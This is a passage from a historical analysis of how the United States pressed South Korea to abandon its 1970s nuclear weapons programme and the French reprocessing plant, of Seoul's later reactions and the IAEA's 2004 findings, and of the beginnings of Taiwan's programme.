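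Park set up two new weapons agencies in late 1970. The Agency for Defense Development worked openly on arms for the South Korean military, while the Weapons Exploitation Committee was covert and answered to the Blue House. Kim Jong-pil, who served as Park's prime minister, remembered Park telling him in 1970 that South Korea had to research atomic bombs because nobody knew when the Americans would go. Oh Won-chul, who was responsible for the secret programme, called Project 890, remembered Park saying in 1972 that the country needed nuclear weapons to keep the peace. Another former official recalled a 1972 plan to work on basic nuclear technology from 1973 and to build the means to produce high-purity plutonium between 1974 and the early 1980s.

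The men published these recollections decades later, and the dates do not quite agree. Han thinks Park considered the programme in 1972 and began it a year later. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, which presents a 1978 CIA study, reports that in late 1974 Park authorised work towards a long-term nuclear option. A later start makes it harder to attribute the programme to a withdrawal that ended in 1971. But if the testimony about 1970 is accurate, Park's interest and Nixon's decision fell in the same year.

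Park felt less safe with fewer American troops in South Korea, and he may have thought that only a nuclear weapon would deter a surprise attack on Seoul. The city held about a third of the country's population and lay only 30 miles from the border with North Korea, so such an attack could destroy it quickly.

American tactical nuclear weapons were already in South Korea and stayed there when the division left. Park began Project 890 anyway, which suggests that warheads on an ally's soil are not enough to reassure it. This case fits Lanoszka's emphasis on conventional forces well, because only an American president could decide to use the warheads, and Park had just watched two presidents decline to use much milder force.

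The case does not prove that troops reassure allies while warheads fail to. Park pursued a bomb even though some 43,000 American troops remained after 1971. Nixon was also approaching China without telling Seoul, and Park seems to have been reacting to the direction of American policy as much as to the number of soldiers. He also still saw value in the nuclear umbrella. In June 1975 he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea was not developing nuclear weapons, but would do everything it could to defend itself, including developing them, if the United States withdrew its umbrella.

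### What the embassy noticed

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and American officials began to watch other countries more closely. In July the outgoing ambassador in Seoul, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" at his embassy that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to produce nuclear weapons eventually. He admitted that the embassy based this only on the planners' growing independence and their doubts about American commitments. A South Korean foreign ministry official had also disclosed that the country's intelligence service and defence ministry opposed ratifying the NPT.

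Better evidence reached Kissinger in November, in an "alert report" from the State Department's policy planning and intelligence staff. According to the report, which Burr published, Park had told Korean journalists that his scientists were under orders to produce atomic bombs by 1977. At an industrial conference, he had said he wanted long-range missiles to hit back at North Korea. American intelligence knew by then that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. A French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, soon confirmed to the Americans that his government was negotiating such sales to both South Korea and Pakistan.

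South Korea had been working towards the purchase since at least May 1972, when its atomic energy institute drew up a schedule for having a reprocessing plant by 1977 and its minister of science and technology visited France to discuss one. South Korea and France concluded an agreement on nuclear cooperation in October 1974. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017), the second part of Burr's collection, credits Richard Lawless, a CIA officer, with discovering the secret programme. In early 1975 he noted that something was "clearly afoot".

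Two American estimates of how long the programme would take differ partly because they covered different things. The alert report estimated that South Korea could have nuclear weapons by 1980 if it violated its safeguards. An interagency study of January 1975 estimated ten years, but for both the weapons and the missiles to deliver them. The study was still secret when Burr wrote, and its conclusion is known only from other documents.

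By 3 March 1975, officials at the National Security Council (1975) had concluded that South Korea was in the initial stages of developing nuclear weapons. They thought a South Korean bomb might lead the Soviet Union or China to promise North Korea nuclear support in a war, and they recognised that the programme partly reflected Park's declining confidence in the United States. The State Department then told the embassy that its basic objective was to discourage the programme and obstruct it as far as possible. Washington would keep sensitive technology out of South Korea, press Seoul to ratify the NPT and watch its nuclear facilities more closely. Habib's successor, Richard Sneider, agreed with the aim but wanted a more direct approach, without "pussy-footing".

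### The suppliers

The United States approached the suppliers before it approached Park. South Korea had to import its reactors, fuel and reprocessing equipment, and would have bought them from other countries if the United States alone had refused to sell. The American campaign therefore depended on the cooperation of two governments that wanted the sales.

Canada was selling South Korea CANDU power reactors, which worried State Department officials because it is easier to divert spent fuel from a CANDU than from the light-water reactors that American firms built. South Korea was also eager to buy a Canadian research reactor. The Canadian ambassador told Sneider that his government was reluctant to sell one because South Korea might divert the plutonium to military use, and Sneider suggested that Washington use its influence to prevent the sale. Accounts differ on whether Canada delivered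 the research reactor. The cables that Burr published record Canada's reluctance but no sale.

After the Indian test, Canada needed little persuading to make ratification of the NPT a condition of the CANDU sale, and South Korea ratified in April 1975. Sneider had also been pressing for ratification, but a Canadian diplomat told the American embassy that Park had decided largely because of the Canadian pressure. Han adds that the Korean government had already agreed to ratify by early March, when the Americans were still settling their policy. South Korea therefore made its first concession mainly in response to a threat to withhold technology, which came from Canada and not from its protector, the United States.

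Ratification committed South Korea to accept safeguards, but Park did not stop the weapons programme. He had agreed to the treaty to get his reactors, and it still allowed him to own a reprocessing plant. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008), which draws on Korean documents released after thirty years, describes a January 1975 letter in which the ambassador in Ottawa reported directly to Park on two years of reactor talks.

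The French cared less about the contract than the Americans had feared. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told American officials that reprocessing sales made little money. France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided that somebody reimbursed the French company, Saint-Gobain, for its costs of about $4 million. In the second of their two memoranda to Kissinger titled *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott could find no reasonable way for Washington to pay. Congress would see direct payment as buying off the French. Compensating South Korea out of its military aid was no better, because the Koreans were already unhappy about cuts to that aid. State Department officials expected South Korea to absorb the cost, which was tiny compared with the reactor loans it hoped to get.

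The United States could keep plutonium out of Park's hands by getting the plant cancelled or by denying it spent fuel to process. In June 1975 the Americans sent Seoul a note interpreting their existing nuclear agreement as giving the United States a veto over the reprocessing of spent fuel from American-supplied reactors. Lodal and Elliott privately called this interpretation "tortured". South Korea accepted it within a few weeks. It had reason to agree, because the State Department was waiting for its answer before recommending an export licence for the first fuel for Kori-1, the country's first power reactor. Canada secured a similar veto over fuel from its own reactors.

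Lodal and Elliott had suggested in their first memorandum that these vetoes might be enough, since a plant without fuel to reprocess would be of little use and Seoul might defer it voluntarily. In the second, they told Kissinger he could either press South Korea to cancel the plant or make no further effort and rely on the NPT, its safeguards and the promises about American and Canadian fuel. But Seoul could break all of these commitments once it had the plant, and its neighbours would assume that it meant to.

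### The loan for Kori-2

South Korea wanted American finance for its second power reactor, Kori-2, which Westinghouse was to build. The $249 million package before Congress consisted of a $132 million loan from the Export-Import Bank and $117 million in further credits and guarantees. In August 1975, Habib, Vest and Lord urged Kissinger to act in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, and enclosed a letter from Thomas Rees, the chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw the bank. Rees had written to the bank's president that his primary concern was a commitment from South Korea not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. Without that commitment, his subcommittee would probably find it "most inadvisable" to go ahead with the financing. Senators had similar concerns.

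The opposition in Congress helped the diplomats. A president who threatens to leave an ally has to persuade it that he would accept the damage to his own position. Here the administration wanted the loan to go through and could truthfully report that Congress was likely to block it. Kissinger therefore did not have to show resolve, and Sneider could deliver the threat almost as friendly advice. The opposition also put pressure on the administration to act. Officials at the US Department of State told the embassy that events in Congress would force a decision whether they liked it or not.

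Kissinger was slower to act than his officials, and in July he reviewed but did not accept their proposal to ask for cancellation. Habib and colleagues guessed that he did not want to put undue pressure on an ally already uncertain of American support. South Vietnam had collapsed that spring. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* suggests another possible reason, that he initially doubted whether Seoul had a weapons programme in mind.

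Lodal and Elliott had a more basic objection to the State Department's plan. The plan assumed that Washington could deal with the reprocessing plant separately from the defence relationship, but South Korea wanted the plant because it doubted that relationship. They complained that the plan did nothing about South Korea's perceived need for long-term nuclear guarantees or America's inability to provide them. Even if the pressure worked, the reasons for wanting a bomb would remain. But they had no reassurance to propose either, and Kissinger approved the State Department's approach in August.

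### "Why Korea and not Japan?"

Sneider made the request to the minister of science and technology, Choe Hyung-sup, on 23 August. Choe said he was surprised and that South Korea wanted the plant only as a learning tool. A few days later, officials from the atomic energy institute told the Americans that the plant was for training. They said they would accept nothing less than the kind of laboratory they had ordered from France, and they doubted that the United States had any right to bar their country from a legitimate part of the nuclear business.

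Sneider lost his enthusiasm for directness after this first round. In a 4 September cable to the US Department of State (1975), declassified only in May 2023, he wrote that the deputy prime minister had warned him of a very serious confrontation with Park if the Americans persisted. Senior officials so feared Park's reaction that they had not yet told him about the request. Sneider thought that the Koreans were only "flirting" with the first stages of a nuclear capability and were a long way from having one. They had offered American technicians unlimited access to the plant and resented what they called arm-twisting. Sneider preferred to wait for the official answer and then look for a compromise.

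Four days later, Lho Shin-yong, the acting foreign minister, gave the official answer. He said that South Korea could not cancel the plant and keep its credibility with France, and that even Japan was doing what South Korea planned to do. Sneider replied that South Korea was now risking the Kori-2 loan and possibly future American support for its nuclear energy programme.

The Koreans' best argument was the comparison with Japan, which was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from the same country and had not ratified the NPT. South Korea had ratified it, as the Americans had asked. Choe took the different treatment to mean that Washington did not trust his government, and Sneider reported that the Koreans resented it.

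American officials replied that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when the economic prospects for reprocessing looked better, and had a much bigger nuclear industry to serve. Sneider also argued that Japan was not on the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would all react to a plutonium plant. These were sensible strategic reasons, but they had little to do with South Korea's commitments or any breach of them. Even the State Department's own bureau for scientific affairs questioned how far the United States could legitimately press an NPT member to give up a small plant that was, on its face, consistent with peaceful use. The Americans could not give the real reason in full without revealing what their intelligence services knew about Project 890.

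Japan gave South Korea little help in the dispute. When an American official briefed the Japanese diplomat Mitsuro Donowaki on it that November, Donowaki said a real possibility of South Korean nuclear weapons would pose a serious problem for Japan.

In October the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, met the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, whose government had claimed that the plant was too small to matter. The Americans told Hahm that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, about enough for three bombs of the Nagasaki type. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel the plant if Washington insisted. The National Security Archive's *New Documents on the Secret U.S.-South Korean Nuclear Controversy, 1975-1976* also highlights a State Department warning that plutonium from ordinary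 power reactors, not just special military ones, could be used in bomb designs.

The Americans would not accept inspection as a substitute for cancellation. When another Korean official promised that the plant would have international safeguards and be open to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer, who headed the scientific bureau, answered that the main worry was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, not safeguards. On 23 October Lho told Sneider that the government had decided it could not cancel the contract at that stage.

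### December 1975

Kissinger's advisers now had to decide whether to push harder. *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum of 18 November (Habib and Lord, 1975), set out four options. The United States could accept the plant with special controls, such as American access and limits on stored plutonium, or ask Park to postpone it for some years. It could also step up its opposition, with help from Canada and France, or go further and ask France to consider cancelling the plant.

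The first choice had a discouraging precedent in Israel, where American officials had inspected the Dimona reactor under Israeli restrictions, then given up the inspections to avoid associating themselves with it any further. If South Korea ever threw off the controls, only the American military presence might deter it from using the plutonium. According to the memorandum, Seoul could then make its restraint depend on that presence, forcing the Americans to keep their troops in the country indefinitely.

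Sneider favoured a postponement of two or three years, during which he would tell Park that Washington understood his interest in keeping a weapons option. He also wanted to directly address Park's fear of losing American nuclear protection. Nobody else in the campaign came as close to proposing reassurance. His superiors rejected the plan because it seemed to condone a Korean bomb, and because Park might later use the option as blackmail whenever the Americans wanted to bring troops home.

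Habib and Lord recommended stronger opposition. They thought the Koreans were partly bluffing and counting on the Americans to back down. The department's scientific bureau thought Park might only be developing the means to build a bomb later, but the intelligence bureau maintained that the plant was essential to a weapons programme in either case. The uncertainty about Park's intentions therefore had little bearing on what to do.

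Kissinger approved the stronger approach on 2 December, while travelling in China with President Gerald Ford. Canada then told the Americans that it had postponed signing its reactor contract. Washington told France it had concluded that South Korea was pursuing a weapon, but did not ask France to break its contract. France kept negotiating with Seoul and promised not to interfere with the American effort.

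On 9 December Sneider raised the matter with Prime Minister Kim Jong-pil. According to Han, Sneider said that the United States could withdraw the Kori-2 loan, that it would not let South Korea reprocess American fuel, and that buying the French plant would affect future nuclear cooperation. Kim replied that his country had neither the money nor the intention to develop nuclear weapons, but he made no promises.

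The American talking points also included offers of wider access to non-sensitive technology, training for Korean scientists, help with making low-enriched reactor fuel, enrichment and reprocessing services abroad, and support for Korean participation in a regional reprocessing plant. The embassy reported to the US Department of State (1975) that Sneider had discussed the French purchase with Korean nuclear officials in mid-December. Korean engineers began to show interest in the American help, and on 22 December Sneider asked Washington for permission to make more positive proposals.

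Kissinger met Canada's foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, in Paris on 17 December, according to the American record. MacEachen told him that American intelligence had convinced Canada to delay its contract, and that he understood the United States would end its nuclear cooperation with South Korea if the French sale went ahead. The United States and Canada, both suppliers to South Korea, were now making the same demand.

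Park gave way after his secretary met Sneider on 26 December. He indicated that he would shelve the plant until South Korea and the United States had reached an agreement, and he put off signing the French contract for six months. Sneider reported progress to Washington on 14 January 1976 (US Department of State, 1976). American and Korean experts met on 22 and 23 January to discuss reactor design and operation, fuel fabrication, reactor safety, reprocessing services and a link between national laboratories. The Americans repeated that all of this cooperation depended on South Korea cancelling the French plant. On 26 January Canada and South Korea signed their nuclear agreement, which covered the sale of reactors.

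Historians usually date the cancellation to that month. Han's documents show that Park shelved the plant and promised to reconsider it, which is less than a formal cancellation. According to the CIA's later study, he ended the negotiations with France in January. MacEachen told Kissinger that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow" to the South Korean plans, and Kissinger agreed.

### Did Washington threaten to end the alliance?

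Many accounts of the episode include a threat to withdraw American protection. Mitchell Reiss argued in 1988 that Washington would have threatened to end its military support unless South Korea stopped its activities, and Seung-Young Kim concluded in 2001 that a threat to withdraw security and economic assistance had slowed the programme. Han points out that both wrote before the main documents were available and relied on interviews and other secondary sources. Other accounts, based on later interviews, attribute a threat to Kissinger, Habib or Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. Rumsfeld's supposed warning dates from May 1976, four months after Park gave up the plant, so it cannot explain that decision, though it could have affected what he did with the rest of the programme.

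Lanoszka finds no document containing an unambiguous threat to end the alliance. The closest is a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, who wrote that Sneider was to threaten to withdraw both economic aid and the American nuclear weapons in Korea. The note is better evidence than an interview given years later, because its author was in Seoul at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But he was reporting what Sneider was supposed to say, not what Park or Kim heard. Threatening to remove the warheads would also have been a weaker threat than ending the alliance, although it would still count as alliance coercion.

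The American instructions suggest otherwise. Habib and Lord stated that their approach did not involve "threats to our political and security relationship" or breaking existing contracts, such as the supply of fuel for Kori-1. All three points that Ambassador Sneider made to Kim on 9 December concerned nuclear trade. His September cable shows that he wanted to avoid a confrontation even over reprocessing.

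But the talking points that came with the same memorandum were less careful. An American official following them would have told the Koreans that being seen as able to separate plutonium independently "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". The State Department could defend this as a prediction, because members of Congress might stop supporting the troops in South Korea if they came to believe it was building a bomb, whatever Kissinger wanted. But a Korean minister hearing it a few months after the fall of Saigon could easily have taken it as a threat.

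Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had given Park a similar warning in Seoul in late August 1975. He said that only a Korean effort to acquire its own nuclear weapons could undermine the political relationship between their countries. Park answered that he had every intention of living up to the NPT. Schlesinger did not ask him to cancel the French plant and named no penalty. But Schlesinger was in charge of the American troops in Korea, and Park was the one person who could end the programme. If Washington used the alliance to coerce Seoul in 1975, this conversation is a more likely example than anything Sneider said about loans.

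The record may also be incomplete where it matters. When Burr published his collection in 2017, part of the Schlesinger conversation on nuclear issues was still classified, and so were some of the key discussions with Korean and French diplomats that winter. The National Security Archive's *Recent Nuclear Declassifications and Denials* (2023) announced further documents on South Korea and criticised American agencies for still withholding historical records without good reason. Newly released documents could still reveal an explicit threat. For now, the claim that Washington threatened to end the alliance over the French plant rests on recollection and on one diplomat's report of another's instructions.

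Scholars who reject the threat as the explanation disagree about what did persuade Park. Lyong Choi argues that Park used the programme as a bargaining chip and dropped it when Washington promised continued military cooperation. According to Han, Lanoszka also gives continued military support much of the credit. Han objects that such accounts show only that one event followed another, not that the Americans gave security promises in exchange for cancelling the plant. He argues that export controls, combined with the offer of help with nuclear energy, persuaded Park.

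Han's case also rests largely on the order of events, but his events are closer together. Park's government refused on 23 October and yielded on 26 December. In between, Sneider warned the prime minister that the loan was at risk, Canada held back its contract, and Korean engineers learned more about what they could have instead. The documents from those nine weeks show no new promise about troops or nuclear protection. If security promises had decided the matter, Sneider's instructions should show some sign of them, but the only proposal of that kind was his own, and it was turned down.

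A purely commercial explanation also has a weakness. France had not refused South Korea any sale. French and Korean officials had recently exchanged visits to discuss reactors, and the State Department expected France to let South Korea reprocess the fuel from any reactors it sold. Park could perhaps have bought both the plant and reactors from France and given up the American loan, and Habib and Lord worried that he might. Either he thought the French a poor substitute for two suppliers with whom he already had contracts, or electricity was not his only concern.

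In the study that the Nautilus Institute presents, the CIA's analysts thought that Park ended the talks with France to avoid friction in the alliance. Hahm had warned his government in the autumn of the broader risks to its relationship with the United States. Neither man needed a threat of American withdrawal to see that a long quarrel with the country's only protector was dangerous. As in West Germany, dependence probably influenced decisions without anyone mentioning it. But the documents on South Korea connect American pressure with specific decisions, which those on West Germany rarely do. The pressure recorded in South Korea's case concerned reactors, fuel and credit.

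By using this lever, the Americans avoided threatening to abandon an ally that already feared abandonment. In terms of the earlier model, they raised the economic penalty for building a bomb without giving Park much new reason to doubt that they would defend him, though they also did nothing to reassure him. In the summer of 1975, the State Department officials who drafted the campaign had predicted that, even if it succeeded, Park would continue his weapons programme, probably more slowly and more secretly.

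## South Korea after the cancellation, 1976 to 2004

Park Chung-hee gave up the French reprocessing plant in January 1976, but he did not suspend Project 890, his secret weapons programme, until December. According to the CIA's study of June 1978, he acted under heavy American pressure, and was more willing to do so because his weapons designers had achieved little and he had no immediate need for a bomb. Peter Hayes and Chung-in Moon, who examined the study for the Nautilus Institute, attribute the suspension mainly to American displays of commitment. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers whose party was trying to cut down a tree at Panmunjom, on the border. The United States responded by sending warships, flying daily practice bombing runs in view of North Korean radar, and cutting down the tree.

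The date of the suspension makes this explanation hard to accept in full. Park stopped the programme in December 1976, a month after Jimmy Carter won the American presidency on a promise to withdraw US troops from South Korea. Park may not have believed Carter, but American pressure and the poor state of the work fit the timing better than growing confidence in American protection does.

### Carter's order to leave

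Carter intended to keep his promise. He disliked supporting a government as repressive as Park's, and after Vietnam he wanted to turn American policy back towards Europe. Within a week of taking office he ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea. According to Lanoszka, the White House did not want an analysis of the likely effects of withdrawing the troops.

Carter formally ordered the withdrawal on 5 May 1977, according to the Wilson Center's *The Carter Chill* (2013). Presidential Directive 12 called for one brigade to leave by the end of 1978 and all ground forces by 1981 or 1982, while the air force would stay. The Heritage Foundation's *Withdrawal of U.S. Ground Forces from Korea* (1977) estimated that ground forces made up about 32,000 of the roughly 40,000 American troops in South Korea. Carter attached no nuclear condition to the order, so Park could not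 keep the troops by accepting nuclear limits.

Almost nobody around Carter liked the plan. When his senior advisers met on 21 April, none of them favoured a quick withdrawal. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, privately argued for a softer policy. General Singlaub, the chief of staff of the UN Command in Seoul, criticised the policy in public, and Carter recalled him. In June the Pentagon gave a House subcommittee many politically sensitive messages from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lanoszka thinks it did so to strengthen opposition in Congress. Rich (1982), who worked on the Korea desk, describes in *U.S. Ground Force Withdrawal From Korea* the bureaucratic manoeuvres officials used to reverse the president's decision.

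The administration also tried to make the withdrawal easier for Park to accept. Two weeks after the directive, Acting Secretary of State Christopher sent Carter papers on the schedule, a compensation package and air force deployments (Christopher 1977, *U.S. Policy in Korea*). Brown then offered Park about $1.9 billion in credits and free equipment (Wampler 2017, *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?*), as well as larger joint exercises and a combined military command. Park wanted all of the compensation delivered before the last troops left, but Brown said he could not promise that.

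Congress had to approve the aid package and was reluctant to do so. In October 1976 the *Washington Post* had exposed the "Koreagate" scandal, in which South Korean agents bribed American congressmen. By April 1978 Carter's advisers had concluded that the scandal made an aid package difficult to pass. Ten days later he announced a slower schedule for withdrawing the first brigade, so the scandal helped to keep American soldiers in South Korea.

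New intelligence finally ended the withdrawal plan. In early 1979 American analysts estimated that North Korea's ground forces were about 70 per cent stronger than they had thought in 1977. They now counted 2,800 tanks and assault guns instead of 1,900, and 37 divisions and brigades instead of 29. Wampler writes that Carter's senior advisers "seized upon" these figures, which gave them a military argument for a course they already preferred. Carter froze the withdrawals in February 1979 and met Park in Seoul at the end of June, a tense meeting where Park lectured him about hypothetical Soviet divisions in Baltimore. On 20 July, when only about 1,500 of the troops had gone, the White House announced that no more combat forces would leave before a further review in 1981. Park agreed to pursue higher defence spending and to take steps to release political prisoners.

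### Public hints and a private threat

South Korean officials began to talk openly about a bomb while the withdrawal was under discussion. The foreign minister told a legislative committee that South Korea, as a sovereign state, could make its own judgement if its security required it. In May 1977 the press carried a flurry of speeches on the nuclear option, some by officials and others with official approval. CIA analysts later concluded that the government wanted to reassure its own public and make Washington reconsider, and they found no sign that it was debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The notes to the journal version of Hayes and Moon's article, *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2011), attribute this judgement to a CIA review of September 1978, separate from the June study.

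Carter responded by recommending that Park be told that "any move to produce nuclear weapons would terminate our security relationship", the plainest threat of abandonment in the South Korean record. Lanoszka considers the threat empty because the planned withdrawal would already change the alliance dramatically. That goes slightly too far, since Carter could still take away the treaty, the aircraft and the nuclear umbrella. But Park knew that the ground troops would leave even if he built no nuclear weapons, so complying would gain him less than it would have a year earlier. Lanoszka quotes the recommendation but does not describe any American delivering the threat to Park.

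The public hints of 1977 fit the bargaining-chip theory well, and *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes several scholars who hold some version of it. But there is little evidence that the hints worked. Hayes and Moon argue that American officials were already trying to reverse the withdrawal for broader strategic reasons, and the papers Brown took to Carter in June 1979 relied on the new estimates of the North Korean army.

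### What stopped and what carried on

The CIA's June 1978 study is the best evidence on the programme itself. After a "careful search of all available information", its analysts found no current work on warhead design or fabrication, no attempt to acquire reprocessing or enrichment, and no stockpile of fissile material. They also described a good deal of research that would reduce the time needed to build a bomb. The table combines their findings with a later report about rockets and assesses how reliable each is.

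| Activity | After December 1976 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead design | Stopped; the designers moved to high-explosives work | Fairly strong, because the CIA knew where the staff had gone |
| Reprocessing | No attempt to acquire a plant; a new fuel institute could test used fuel rods but not reprocess them | Strong on large purchases, weaker on laboratory work |
| Missiles | Resumed in September 1977; test firings began in April 1978 | Strong, with dates, departments and a test range |
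| High explosives | Continued | Strong on the work itself; a nuclear purpose is inference |
| Laser enrichment | South Korea had bought laser systems | Weak; the CIA inferred a possible programme from the purchases |
| Long-range rockets | South Korea reportedly obtained American designs for the Atlas Centaur in 1979 | Weak; a congressman's letter passed on what others had told him |

The explosives work mattered because conventional explosives can set off a nuclear weapon by squeezing a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The CIA considered this the hardest part of configuring a weapon. The missile was a Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile that South Korean engineers were modifying to hit targets on the ground. The Americans had earlier made them accept a range limit of 180 kilometres. The engineers now hoped the tests would persuade Park to approve a missile with a range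 of 300 to 500 kilometres, to be ready by about 1985.

The dates give some support to blaming Carter for all this. The missile work resumed four months after his directive, in the month the first 1,000 soldiers left. Lanoszka also cites a claim that in November 1976, the month of Carter's election, Park told his senior economic adviser to develop a full nuclear industry quietly. But the CIA's analysts also attributed the work to the research institutes' wish to keep their staff and projects, and thought the leadership tolerated it because it kept the option open without committing anyone to a bomb. Some of Park's staff had concluded from Israel, which received American military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work, that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean capability as well.

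The government did not try again to buy the means of making plutonium, although American protection looked weaker in 1977 than at any time since Nixon's troop withdrawal. The United States had blocked the foreign suppliers, and the American and Canadian vetoes on reprocessing remained. Secretly diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of detection, according to the CIA study. South Korea had also committed about $5 billion to light-water reactors, largely with American export finance. These obstacles did not depend on Park's trust in the alliance, so they remained while Carter was damaging that trust. The episode is an imperfect test of whether denying technology works without trust, because Park may have lost only some of his. Few troops left, and the American ambassador reported that Park had become "reconciled" to losing the ground forces.

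### Chun Doo-hwan and Reagan

The head of South Korea's intelligence service shot Park dead on 26 October 1979. Rumours spread that the American CIA had arranged the killing to end his nuclear programme, but they fit badly with the agency's calm 1978 assessment. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in a coup that December, crushed an uprising in the city of Kwangju the following May and became president in August 1980. His government sentenced the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung to death for allegedly instigating the uprising.

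Saving Kim became a main aim of American diplomacy in Carter's last months. Brown made a final appeal to Chun in December 1980, and afterwards wrote, "We have taken our best shot; I hope it is enough." Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 determined to restore the alliance. His administration secured the commutation of Kim's sentence and reaffirmed the American security commitment.

According to Hayes and Moon, the settlement had a nuclear side. They write that Chun was desperate for American recognition after his violent rise to power, so in 1981 he shrank the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, dropped "atomic" from its name, and scrapped what remained of Park's weapons and missile programmes. In return he got some American support for his dictatorship.

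Wampler's documents record the American effort to save Kim in some detail, but Hayes and Moon cite no document in which Reagan's officials asked for the nuclear cuts or Chun offered them. The exchange is an inference from two events that happened at about the same time. The inference is reasonable, because Chun badly needed American approval and the cuts were an obvious way to please Washington. He may also have had domestic reasons for closing his predecessor's expensive projects.

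### The experiments that came out in 2004

In 1981, the year Chun cut the institute, its scientists began to make plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned the details two decades later and set them out in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). Between July and December 1981, the scientists put a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a Seoul research reactor for 82 days. In April and May 1982, they dissolved the assembly and tried to separate the plutonium. It had produced about 0.7 grams, of which South Korea estimated that less than 40 milligrams ended up in the resulting solution.

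South Korea's reports to the agency were false. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as being in the reactor, although the scientists had already dissolved it, and in 1983 the government reported that it had discarded an unirradiated assembly. In November 1997 inspectors found two suspicious particles in samples from the site. They raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until 31 March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first.

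The enrichment experiments came later, in January, February and May 2000, when scientists at the institute's Daejeon site used lasers to separate uranium isotopes. They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. It averaged 10.2 per cent uranium-235 and reached 77 per cent, not far below the level in a typical weapon. South Korea had refused requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted the experiments in August 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires fuller reporting.

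Through further questioning, the inspectors learned that South Korean scientists had produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it, and that some of it was later used in the laser experiments. Between 1979 and 1981, South Korean scientists had also tried to enrich uranium chemically. They wanted to show that the method could reach the 3 per cent enrichment needed for reactor fuel, but they reached only 0.72 per cent, barely above the natural level.

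The agency's director general called the failure to report this work "a matter of serious concern". He also found that the quantities were not significant and saw no indication that the experiments had continued. The agency's governing board agreed on 26 November 2004. It welcomed South Korea's corrective action and cooperation, and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 2004).

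Lanoszka treats the violations of the early 1980s as evidence that South Korea's nuclear misbehaviour outlived Park. The reporting failures support this, but the experiments are weak evidence of a continuing plan to build a bomb, because a weapon needs thousands of times more plutonium than the scientists made. South Korea said that they had acted out of scientific interest and without the government's knowledge, and the agency found no sign that they had repeated the plutonium experiment. Still, the false reports and refused visits make it hard to believe that curiosity was the only motive, and the work taught skills that a weapons programme would need. Hayes and Moon argue that the Americans would have quickly noticed a secret South Korean weapons programme. That may be true of a full programme, but international inspectors took fifteen years to find the first trace of the plutonium work.

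American pressure ended the foreign purchases and helped to end the organised work on a warhead, but some interest in nuclear weapons survived, first in Park's institutes and then perhaps only among scientists. It is harder to say how much renewed protection contributed to the later restraint. South Korea suspended the weapons programme before Carter reversed his troop withdrawal. Between 1979 and 1981 the troops stayed, Park died and a new ruler needed American recognition, and all three favoured restraint. When the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991 and 1992 but left its conventional forces there, no new weapons programme followed. That fits Lanoszka's view that allies care more about troops than about warheads. But the laser experiments took place in 2000, with those troops still in the country, so fear of abandonment does little to explain them.

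## Taiwan, 1964 to 1988: pressure on an ally that was losing its treaty

Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, though he never completed his troop withdrawal from South Korea. By then the United States had been pressing Taiwan over its nuclear work for years, and it kept most of its influence after the treaty ended. But for a long time it could not get lasting compliance. Taiwan's leaders gave assurances in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and each time American officials later found work that was hard to reconcile with them. The programme ended only in 1988, after one of its senior engineers had informed for the CIA for several years.

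### China's bomb and Nixon's visit

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had controlled little more than Taiwan since it lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, and the Communist government in Beijing claimed the island. In October 1964 China tested a nuclear weapon. According to Farley (2019), in *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, this alarmed Taipei because the United States might hesitate to come to Taiwan's aid if China could strike back with nuclear weapons. A CIA estimate cited in Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* links the test directly to the founding of the Chungshan Institute, the military research centre that housed the first weapons project.

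The United States learned of the project early. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a historian with good contacts in Taiwan's security bureaucracy, told the US embassy that Chiang was behind it. The vice minister of defence thought the idea "impractical", but Chiang insisted. The government first tried to buy a suitable reactor from the West German company Siemens, which offered a 50-megawatt model (Burr 1999, *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*). The embassy wanted to block the sale, but the State Department refused because Washington could not in good faith oppose a reactor that came with international safeguards. The deal still fell through, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, Wu Ta-you, persuaded him that the military's plan was too expensive and bound to cause a confrontation with the United States.

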